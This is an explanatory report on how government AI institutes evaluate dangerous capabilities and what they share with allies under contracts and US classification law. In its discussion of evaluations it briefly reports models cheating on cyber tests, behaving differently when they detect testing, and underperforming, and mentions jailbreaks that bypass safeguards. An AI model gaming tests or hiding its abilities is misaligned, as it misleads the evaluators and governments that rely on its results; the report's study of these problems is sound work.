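# Classified findings on dangerous AI capabilities, and what allied AI institutes withhold from one another

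## The institutes, their tests and the degrees of secrecy

Since late 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test the most capable artificial intelligence models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these early institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory power. Their central work was to find out what a model can do in areas such as cyber attack and the misuse of chemistry and biology. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology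 (NIST). The European Union assigned similar testing to its AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law.

The institutes publish some of what they learn and withhold the rest, because an agreement with the developer may bind them, the details may help an attacker, or secrecy law may apply. Like the public, another government, even a close ally, may never see a result that bears on its own security. Germany decided only in June 2026 to found an institute. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) judge that until the new institute has built up its capacity, the country's ability to foresee and respond to the risks of advanced AI will depend heavily on what foreign institutes choose to share.

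### How an evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of how far an AI model can help with, or carry out, an act that could cause serious harm. The procedure is much the same for a harmless skill such as bicycle repair. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could let a person with no repair experience do a bicycle mechanic's work. The procedure in this example follows *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, guidance that the institutes of nine countries and the EU completed in July 2026.

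The question "Can it help with bicycles?" is too vague to measure, so the testers ask whether the model, given a written description of a common fault in the brakes, gears or wheels, names the cause and gives correct repair instructions. They also write down what the test leaves out, such as electric bicycles and whether a beginner could physically carry out the instructions, because these exclusions limit what anyone may later claim from the result.

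The testers then write 400 tasks, each describing a fault (such as a chain that slips under load or a brake that squeals in the wet), and working mechanics agree on the right answer to each. The testers keep the tasks off the internet because a model trained on them could score well from memory.

Elicitation means bringing out the model's full ability. The same model may do badly with a curt question and well with a careful one, or it may refuse to answer at all, so the testers vary the wording, let the model reason for longer, and record whether the developer's safeguards were on. Testers who adjust their wording until the model does well on a set of questions can no longer use that set to measure its ability. The Network counts doing so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the tasks to avoid it. Of the 400, the testers might study five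 by hand, tune on another 295, and leave the last 100 unseen until the final run.

For a human baseline, the testers give the same 100 questions to people. Suppose novices with a search engine get 55 right, working mechanics get 87, and the model gets 83. A program can mark multiple-choice answers. For free-text answers, the testers often use a second model as the marker and check a sample of its marks against human judgement.

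*What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), a post by the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), happens to use the same score. It gives 83 right out of 100 a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89, the range to expect if the testers repeated the exercise with different but similar questions. The model has therefore clearly beaten the novices, but this result doesn't show whether it is worse than the mechanics. Halving the interval would take about four times as many questions.

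A finding is the judgement an institute draws from an evaluation, as distinct from its test items, methods and raw outputs. Here the finding might read, "the model gives written repair advice about as good as a working mechanic's". That would not show that novices with the model would mend more bicycles. To learn that, the institute would need an uplift study, which compares beginners using the model with beginners using only the internet. The Network's guidance defers uplift studies, along with tests of models that act on their own with software tools. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so the members have agreed on much of how to arrive at an 83 but, in this document at least, not on what a government should conclude from it.

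A score can also be wrong in ways that the number doesn't show. Models sometimes find the answers online or exploit a flaw in the marking, and some behave differently when the input reveals that they are being tested. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To rely on a finding, an outsider therefore needs the settings and some account of the transcripts as well as the score. An institute could share all of this if the 400 questions were about bicycles, but marked answers to questions about making a pathogen would amount to instructions for making one.

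### Four degrees of openness

ISED distinguishes three audiences for an evaluator's results: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. State secrecy adds another, much smaller audience. Combined with the agreements that developers sign, these audiences give four degrees of openness.

| Degree | Who can read the material | What keeps others out |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Nothing |
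| Confidential under an agreement with the developer | The developer, the institute's testers, and anyone else the agreement admits | The terms of the agreement |
| Sensitive but unclassified | Officials and vetted outsiders with a legitimate need | The institute's or government's handling rules |
| Classified | People with a security clearance and a need to know | Secrecy law |

ISED wants openness to be the default. For the bicycle test, that would mean publishing the score with its interval, the baseline, the model version and settings, and a description of how the testers built the question set, perhaps with a few invented examples in place of the real questions.

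Confidentiality agreements matter because developers often let institutes test a model before its release, an arrangement called pre-deployment access. The developer needs to protect an unreleased product, and the institute needs to protect its test questions, since a developer who saw them could train the next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing works only if both sides can keep such things private, and that current arrangements protect the testers especially poorly. An institute can hold a finding that no secrecy law covers and still be unable to share it with an ally because the developer has not agreed. A developer might hesitate because, as Pralle and colleagues point out, it fears that information it gave voluntarily to the German institute would reach a regulator. They suggest that the institute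 may have to limit what it tells regulators to general findings that do not concern any one developer.

The handling of sensitive but unclassified material depends more on judgement than on law or contract. A typical case is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Publishing a jailbreak in full shows people how to misuse the model, but keeping it entirely secret means nobody can use it to repair the model. ISED suggests sending such results securely to the developer or to government bodies such as the Network's members, and sharing hazardous question sets only with vetted recipients who need them. The marking on a page is a poor guide to how the material should be handled. Every page of the Network's *Best Practice*, which anybody can download, is marked "OFFICIAL", the British label for routine government business.

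Classified material is open only to cleared people who need it for their work, and a foreign official can read it only if the state that owns the secret permits it. AI testing was linked early on to agencies that routinely handle such material. In November 2024 the US institute took the lead of a taskforce on AI and national security that included the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency. Its subjects ranged from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

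These degrees apply to the parts of an evaluation, so one test can fall under all four. The headline score may be public while the developer's configuration is confidential, the jailbreak sensitive and the question set classified. The degrees can also overlap, so sharing a classified finding about a borrowed model may require the developer's consent as well as the state's. A restricted result is one kept from the public, whether by classification or by an agreement with the developer. Withholding means keeping a result, or the model needed to produce one, from a partner who could use it.

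### The Network

The forum where the institutes might have settled such matters began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It grew out of a statement of intent that governments released at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy signed the statement and were potential members, but in September the US government named Kenya as the final member for the time being. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair.

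The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' one-page *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four priorities for its members: they would advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, work towards common practices for testing it, seek shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret tests ("guidance"), and share information and tools with countries at every level of development ("inclusion"). The sentence that matters most for secrecy is under testing, where the members' work "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate".

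That promise is weak, because a member that never shared a domestic result would not have broken it. "May" makes the sharing optional, and "as appropriate" lets each member decide when the option arises. Some form of the word "appropriate" qualifies all four priorities. The members specified no test of what is appropriate, no deadline and no secure channel. This need not imply bad faith. Ten governments with different secrecy laws and very different relations with the developers could hardly have promised more in a one-page text, and a looser commitment let Kenya and the United States agree to the same wording.

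A year later, in early December 2025, members met in San Diego alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the change on 8 December in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, citing a draft document that described a "re-focus" of priorities. Ministers said the next day, in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), that the new name reflected the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. Britain became Network Coordinator.

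The UK government did not explain why the Network dropped the word "safety" from its name. The British and American institutes had both removed the word from their names earlier that year, which probably influenced the Network's choice, though this is an inference. The US government was blunter about its purposes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

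Since then the members have worked mainly on method, including through joint tests that began with a 2024 pilot on general knowledge, hallucinations and languages. They openly acknowledge that they have settled little about secrecy. AISI's summary of their discussions, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), records agreement that evaluators should disclose their methods and that others should in principle be able to repeat the work. It lists what information evaluators should and should not share as an open question. The Canadian post from July, with its trusted recipients and selective disclosure, is one member's non-binding answer. Thurnherr (2025) made an earlier proposal, also non-binding, in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, stressing that the factors behind each decision to share keep shifting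 and need continuous monitoring.

When the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members as at the launch. Germany announced its institute on 31 August and, according to Pralle and colleagues, intends it to join the international network of such bodies. It is unclear whether it has been admitted.

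### What a joint assessment would have to answer

A joint assessment is a judgement that several governments reach together on how serious an AI threat is. The Network's founders agreed that any risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024). These qualities suit a careful study done without urgency. In a crisis over a restricted result, governments would give up transparency first, and a partner without the model or the test questions could not reproduce anything. The list also leaves out speed. Whatever the procedure, governments facing a dangerous model would need answers to four questions.

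Evaluations address what a model can do, and two members have already published one together. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. For a more alarming model, the partners would also need to know how hard the testers had tried to elicit its abilities and whether the safeguards were on.

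A capability behind a company's access controls poses a different problem from one in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that evidence, a capability limited to a company's approved customers in spring may be available to everyone by the end of the year.

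Test scores are less useful for judging how fast harm could follow. A software attack can come within hours of someone obtaining the tool, whereas a biological weapon still requires materials, a laboratory and practice. Much also depends on who is trying and how quickly defenders can repair their systems. Intelligence services and cyber-defence agencies are more likely than an AI institute to know either.

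The last question, logically, is what governments should do. They might warn hospitals and power companies, press the developer to restrict access, or wait. Allies with identical findings could reasonably choose differently because their exposure differs. There is a case for asking this question first. In July 2026 the French institute, INESIA, advised evaluators short of time and access to start with the decision their work will inform and ask what results would change the next step, according to AISI's summary. An ally that has done this may be able to act without the score, the test questions or the model, if someone it trusts will tell it whether the result is above or below a particular threshold.

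## Why results on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats are held back

An institute can warn an ally by sharing only part of an evaluation, because some parts would help an attacker far more than others. Suppose the institute repeats the bicycle test with questions about laboratory work on a dangerous virus, and the model again gets 83 out of 100. The institute's file contains a threat model, the test items, an answer key, the elicitation method, the transcripts of the model's answers, the score, a list of weaknesses the testers found in the model's safeguards, and an overall judgement.

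### What an attacker would gain and an ally would lose

The threat model sets out who might do harm, by what route, and where an AI model would help them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Their example is a small group with at most undergraduate science degrees and about $15,000 in resources. Specialised laboratory technique is the main obstacle for such people, so a model that gave expert advice on it would be a concern. A hostile reader learns almost nothing from a description this general, but a description that named the agent, the suppliers and the step where earlier attempts had failed would be much closer to a plan. An ally needs at least the general version to tell whether the 83 concerns amateurs or a state laboratory, and so which of its own defences need attention.

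Good questions about making a weapon focus on the steps that matter, so the full set of test questions would show a hostile reader roughly what to learn. The answer key is more dangerous. The literature on any laboratory subject contains mistakes, and methods that work only in practised hands, and a key checked by experts separates what works from what doesn't. But an ally without the questions and the key cannot rerun the test or catch errors in it. It could write its own questions, which would take time and scarce experts but would provide a separate check. Thurnherr warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that institutes which share too much may drift into a research "monoculture", where nobody checks a result by a different method.

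Testers can make a test item less dangerous without hiding all of it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a Meta model, describes private tests of workflows that lead directly to harmful biological agents or to stand-ins for them. A stand-in lowers the risk, though the technique may still carry over to the real agent. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample question with the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see the kind of task the model faced, the length of the hidden steps (about 600 words), and that the question was of roughly average difficulty for the test. An ally could use these details to judge how demanding the test was, but not to check whether the answer key was right.

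Some details of the elicitation method, such as the model having a search tool and time to reason, would help an attacker very little. The exact prompts or extra training that brought out the model's full ability are riskier to share because they would work for anyone with similar access. Thurnherr lists the leak of such methods among the risks of sharing. But an ally without any account of the method can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or half-hearted testing.

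The transcripts are probably the most dangerous part of the file, since even the wrong answers, once an expert has marked them, show a reader which mistakes to avoid. They are also the best evidence of whether the score reflects what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one new model, describes an example. Much of the biological testing used a version without the usual safeguards, but even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, so somebody who saw only the score could mistake a refusal for inability.

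The score itself, 83 out of 100, contains no instructions. Without it, an ally can't tell how large the danger is, but the number is of little use without a rule for interpreting it. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, the testers record in advance that a result under 60%, the level of the novices, would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while anything higher would only call for further tests. Under that rule, an 83 would not yet be cause for alarm. Separate scores for each step are more sensitive than a total because they show an attacker which steps to trust the model with and which require help from elsewhere.

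A hostile reader can use a weakness in a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak, the same day they learn of it. An ally that isn't told can't check whether the models its own ministries and hospitals use have the same weakness. The weakness stops being sensitive once the developer fixes it, but developers can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The overall judgement may be a single sentence, for instance that the model could help a novice make a known weapon. A hostile reader learns from it that the model is worth trying. An ally would miss this part most, but could easily misread it, because the meaning of "below the threshold" depends on which threshold was used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly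 help" an attacker and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company acknowledges that its models may give significant help, but holds that they fall short of the new threshold.

A judgement can also be stronger than the evidence for it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems automating research was very low. METR had access to non-public material and concluded in its original review that the company's report did not adequately support the claim. An ally that receives a one-line judgement on a weapon has the same reason to ask what evidence supports it, although METR's review was not about weapons.

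An ally could often decide whether to act using only the general threat model, the score, the rule for interpreting the score and the institute's judgement. It needs the answer key and transcripts mainly to check the institute's work, and these are among the parts that would help an attacker most.

### How the four domains differ

The US Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, without any official having to decide so. A serious test of an AI model's knowledge of weapon design therefore needs writers and markers with security clearances, because they must know the right answers.

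OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used no classified information when it tested its o1 model in 2024. It acknowledged that it therefore could not assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy's help. A nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the questions for two of the tests, and OpenAI published a score of 70%. Such a score measures only what a model knows about the unclassified part of the subject.

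Since April 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts began by red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, playing the part of people trying to misuse it. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The agency later extended the work to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

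Anthropic has since reported that, after a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave it a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency had written the list at a classification level where Anthropic's staff could read it. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

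The classifier was awkward to test because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic could not reveal its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial ones. It ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the labels were right. They repeated this process to make the classifier more precise. In preliminary tests it caught 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

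The three figures imply that about three quarters of the prompts were worrying. The classifier raised no false alarms on the remaining quarter, but with only hundreds of prompts in the whole set, this is weak evidence that it can sort real traffic. In real use it did raise false alarms, for example over conversations about news from the Middle East, though a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

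Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has no secrets to protect. Her argument is strong against any claim that the classifier stops secrets from leaking out of the model, but weaker if a model can combine public facts into something that a government would want to classify. The NNSA's red team was well placed to find out whether Claude could do that. Anthropic's account describes the safeguard in detail but omits how much Claude helped the testers, which is the finding an ally would most want.

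The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, is also cautious about what it publishes on nuclear risks. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because publications on the subject may create "information and attention hazards". An information hazard is content that an attacker could use, while an attention hazard contains nothing usable but draws attackers to an idea or a tool. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 has long sections on chemical and biological risks and on cyber risks, but no section on nuclear weapons.

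In biology and chemistry, most of the relevant facts are in journals and textbooks, but a would-be attacker does not know which of the many published methods works, in what order to take the steps, or what to do when one fails. A set of questions and answers can provide that knowledge even if every fact in it is public. An official who reviews the questions one at a time may therefore approve each one and still release a dangerous set.

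Anthropic's outside experts score a model from 0 to 4, largely on how well it selects information. A 0 means it offers nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 1 means it gives a rudimentary summary of the published record, and a 2 means it gives specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. A 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means the model offers insights that few people in the world could provide. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. An ally that received only the average chemistry score would not know how sharply the experts disagreed.

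Evaluators can get around some of the secrecy by testing the same skill on a defensive task. Anthropic and a partner firm gave teams 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of the general biologists, and seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. Anthropic could publish this in some detail because it is much safer to describe how to protect a crop than how to attack one. It is uncertain whether skill at defence predicts skill at attack, so a cautious government would probably want both tests.

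Cyber results lose their sensitivity faster. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that Anthropic had declared its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release because it could find serious flaws in software. A test of such a model can turn up flaws in programs that millions of people use, and until the software's maker issues a patch, the transcript may contain a working method of attack. The findings can't be kept entirely secret, because the maker needs to know about the flaws to fix them. Once users have installed the patch, the transcript is of little use to an attacker.

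A cyber test is safer to publish if vendors have already patched the flaws it uses. Anthropic's September card includes results from four cyber tests, one named after a numbered version of the Firefox browser. A biological result has no equivalent of a patch and may stay dangerous for decades. But a patched flaw doesn't stop the model from looking for others, so the finding about its ability remains important to an ally even after the transcript has become harmless. An ally also loses more from a short delay in cyber than in biology, because it probably runs the same software.

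### Trade secrets, spoiled tests and national advantage

Some reasons for withholding a result would apply even if it could not help anyone build a weapon. Institutes depend heavily on what developers volunteer. UK AISI writes in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it could not have done this work without the non-public tools and safeguard details that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it. Thurnherr expects that if an institute shared such material too freely, companies with no legal duty to cooperate would give it less. An ally that received one result might then miss out on later ones.

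Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, gives a non-exhaustive list of four grounds for removing passages from the company's public risk reports: legal obligations (including national security restrictions and contracts), trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic commits to disclosing each removal and aiming to give a brief reason, though in many cases that reason will be very general. Readers may therefore struggle to tell whether a passage was removed for public safety or to protect trade secrets.

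Leaked questions can also spoil a test. A later model could score well from memory, or a developer could train a model to refuse exactly those questions, making it look safer than it is. Each additional institute that holds the questions adds to the risk of a leak, but an institute can avoid this by sharing its finding without the questions.

A threat model based on real events may expose whoever observed them. Anthropic (2026) reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 it had disrupted malicious uses of Claude in seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development, and had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". An intelligence service may learn of similar attempts from an informant or an intercepted message. If an institute published a threat model that matched one group's plans too closely, the group would know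 somebody was watching. The service can often protect its source by describing the type of attacker and leaving out the case, so protecting sources is a better reason to make a threat model vaguer than to withhold it.

The desire for national advantage is harder to separate from concern for safety. Thurnherr points out that a leaked result can steer a rival state towards research it would not have thought promising, and that methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful. Allies also compete with one another in AI, and a government that wants to protect its companies' lead can give the same public explanation as one that fears a leak to terrorists.

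### Whether a bare score would help an attacker

Critics of secrecy can reply that a bare score contains nothing an attacker could use, and that developers publish such scores themselves. In Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic also disclosed that it treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not as a substitute for the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. It is hard to see what a government would protect by classifying equivalent scores when a company publishes its own.

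Excessive secrecy also does harm. McCaslin and colleagues argue that outsiders need detailed results to avoid both too much caution and too little, and that early results give society time to prepare. They also describe how a developer that publishes only tests run with safeguards on can make its model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Governments face similar demands for detail. When CAISI announced tests, some in classified settings, of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, the former White House cyber official Devin Lynch wrote that it would have to publish what it was testing for as well as whom it was testing with.

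Developers differ in how much they disclose, which weakens the critics' case a little. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google had published only a brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's document on Opus 4.5 ran to about 150 pages, but the company still withheld the results of several tests it mentioned.

The main argument for withholding a score is that publishing it shows attackers which model to seek. Thurnherr makes this point about estimates of specific risks, which might give a malicious actor an incentive to break into a model. This attention hazard is real only if the attacker doesn't already know that the model is capable, has some way of getting hold of it, and can't discover its ability on their own.

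The argument that publishing results helps attackers is weak for a model like Mythos 5.1. Its developer has advertised its abilities, so an attacker would learn little new from a government's score, and outsiders can reach the version with relaxed safeguards only after vetting. The argument is stronger for an unreleased model, because thieves and spies could learn from a published score that the model exists. That danger shrinks once the developer announces the model.

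The case for withholding results is strongest for open-weight models. A table ranking freely downloadable models by their skill with weapons questions would show an attacker which one to use. It would help novices most, because they can't tell which answers are right, whereas an expert could make the comparison alone. But defenders also most need a warning about these models, because nobody can recall them after release. It is probably sensible to tell defenders privately first and later publish a coarse result that doesn't rank the models.

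Hiding only the alarming scores would not work for long. If an institute usually published its results but released none for one prominent model, attackers would infer that the model was dangerous. To keep dangerous results secret, the institute has to withhold harmless ones too, so the public loses far more information than just the few dangerous results.

The argument that results could help attackers choose a model therefore justifies withholding the score and the overall judgement, for some models and for a limited time. It doesn't justify withholding the number of questions, the human baseline, the rule for reading the score or an outline of the elicitation, because none of these would help an attacker choose. Secrecy about these details is the most likely to be excessive. The case for withholding the answer key, the transcripts and the unrepaired weaknesses doesn't depend on this argument,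 because they are dangerous in themselves, and few critics want them published. The argument justifies withholding results from an ally only to the extent that the ally might leak them.

Outsiders can't tell whether an institute or a developer has withheld too much, because they can't see the missing parts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI institute, and publish its statement about them. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to read a nearly complete text and say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable. The review is required only when the model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the cuts would prevent readers from meaningfully assessing the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also demand a review, but had not done so when The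 Next Web reported on this in 2026.

If the test behind a nuclear score is classified, the score may be classified too, however little it would help an attacker.

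## How a result is classified and cleared for an ally

In the United States, a test score can become classified in three ways. An authorised official may decide that its release would do damage, the testers may have drawn on material that was already classified, or the score may reveal something about nuclear weapons. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, governs the first two (the text is in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*). The order is still in force. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) names it as the source of the rules for all three American classification levels. That paper comes from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government.

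### Who may make a result secret

Under the order, a first decision to make information secret is called original classification and must meet four conditions. An authorized official must make the decision. The information must belong to the US government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. It must fall under one of eight permitted subjects. Finally, the official must conclude that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

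The condition about government control explains why a company can publish a score that a government would classify. Anthropic's outside biologists were working for the company when they scored Mythos 5.1, so the order gave no official the power to classify the result. If CAISI ran the same test, or paid a contractor to run it, an official could classify the result.

Few officials hold this power. The secretaries of defense, energy and homeland security can classify up to Top Secret, but the secretaries of commerce and health only up to Secret, according to the president's list in the Federal Register's *Original Classification Authority* (2010). CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. The department's *Information Security and Classification Management* lists only three people with the authority, none of whom works at CAISI: the secretary, the director for security, and a deputy under secretary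 at the bureau that runs export controls.

A CAISI tester who believes that a new result should be classified must therefore protect it as if it already were, and promptly send it to an agency that has the authority to classify it and an interest in the subject. For a biological result, that might be the health or defense department. The agency has 30 days to decide, which is reasonable for a careful decision about a virology test but too long for a result about an unpatched software flaw.

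The classification level depends on the harm a leak could be expected to cause: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Damage includes harm to foreign relations. To classify a bare score of 83, an official would have to explain how its release could hurt the country, for example by showing attackers which open-weight model to download. An official who significantly doubts the need to classify must leave the information unclassified, and one who doubts the level must choose the lower. Outsiders can't enforce these rules in court because the order excludes them from judicial review.

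Three of the permitted subjects cover most AI test results. Biological, chemical and nuclear results fall under weapons of mass destruction, and cyber results fall under the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The third subject, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", could cover almost any result about a powerful model. A threat model based on an informant's report would fall under intelligence sources.

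Officials may not use classification to hide a mistake, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The ban on restraining competition should stop an official from hiding a result merely to protect an American company's sales. This safeguard is probably weak, because the subjects that may be classified are so broad that an official with a commercial motive could usually give an acceptable reason.

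Every original classification decision needs a date or event that ends the secrecy. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. This suits cyber results fairly well, because the official could choose the release of a patch as the event. The time limits don't apply in the same way to key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

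### How secrecy spreads to new documents

Most testers will never need an original classification decision, because they will be working with information that someone else has already classified. Anyone who summarises or restates classified information must carry its marking over to the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it requires training but not original classification authority. If another agency wrote the test questions and classified them as Secret, a CAISI tester who describes them in a report must mark that passage Secret.

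The score of 83 is harder to classify because it doesn't restate any question. The tester has to check a classification guide, which lists which facts about a subject are secret and at what level. If the guide lists AI models' performance on the test, the 83 is Secret. If not, the tester must judge whether the number reveals anything secret. Commerce's guide, which only its personnel may read, dates from October 2020, three years before the government announced its AI institute. Guides from the defense, energy and homeland security departments are therefore likely to settle many of these cases. They may soon settle more, because a presidential order of June 2026 told agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for advanced models (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026).

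Under the order's rule on compilation, officials may also classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that no single item reveals, and that connection meets the test of damage. A set of biology questions could qualify, so an official might release ten sample questions but classify the full set. Likewise, a table of scores for each laboratory step might be Secret even though the total score is not.

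Some of the order's rules limit how far classification spreads. Authors have to mark each portion of a document separately, so a reader can see which paragraphs are classified. When only a small part of the text is classified, authors should put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable. An institute that follows these rules from the start can send its main report to many more partners.

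Cleared readers who think an agency has classified something wrongly can challenge the marking and eventually appeal to an interagency panel. The panel is slow. In August 2026, ISOO put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals, over half of which arose because an agency missed its deadline. A successful challenge would probably come too late to help an ally facing a newly released model.

### Nuclear weapons information

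The ordinary rules give way when a result concerns nuclear weapons. Restricted Data, a category created by the Atomic Energy Act, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material for them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Under the Energy Department's regulations, in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits this definition is presumed secret until the department's director of classification decides. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

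This presumption doesn't depend on government ownership. If someone in the United States produces the information privately, the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary must determine in writing whether it is Restricted Data, and neither may delegate the decision. It is unclear how this would apply to a chatbot, because the regulation refers to information that "persons" generate, and a model that combined public facts into a workable design would produce text that no person had written. The company that ran the model, or the user who asked, might count as the person.

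The department also has a "no comment" policy, under which people with access to the secrets do not confirm or deny the accuracy of what others publish on the subject. A cleared expert who marks a model's answers right or wrong confirms some and denies others, so the marked answers may be secret even if the expert adds nothing else. A score for each question has the same problem. A single total over many questions reveals much less, which is an argument for a classification guide that allows its release.

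Restricted Data can go abroad only on terms set by statute. The section on international cooperation in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* allows the government to exchange atomic weapons data with another nation to improve that nation's weapons only if that nation has already made substantial progress in developing them. Britain meets this condition and has had a nuclear defence agreement with the United States since 1958. The Defense Department may also give allies the data they need to develop defence plans, train personnel, develop compatible delivery systems, or assess how potential enemies could use atomic weapons. Since 1994 the law has also allowed exchanges for controlling nuclear material, verifying treaties and setting common standards for classifying such data.

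Helping a foreign institute judge an AI model is not among these purposes. Lawyers might fit it under the assessment of enemies if the model could help a hostile state, but a finding about amateurs would fit badly. The route also requires a formal agreement for cooperation and a determination that the exchange won't create an unreasonable risk. Another section of the U.S. Code requires an agreement even for military data that has been moved out of the category. An American nuclear finding would therefore reach Britain's defence ministry more easily than it would reach AISI, and it might not reach most other members of the Network at all.

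### Sensitive results that are not secret

American agencies use the label "controlled unclassified information" for material that isn't classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects. A developer's trade secrets will often fall into this class when CAISI holds them. Under the rules in the eCFR, which are meant to encourage sharing, agencies should give access when it serves a lawful government purpose and nothing else forbids it. If an official has checked the agency's policy and still has significant doubt about whether to add a restriction, the official should not add it.

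One of the permitted restrictions, NOFORN ("no foreign dissemination"), can nevertheless shut out every ally. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as a bar on sharing in any form with foreign governments, foreign nationals or international organisations. The same marking exists for classified documents, but an American result may be closed to AISI even if it is unclassified.

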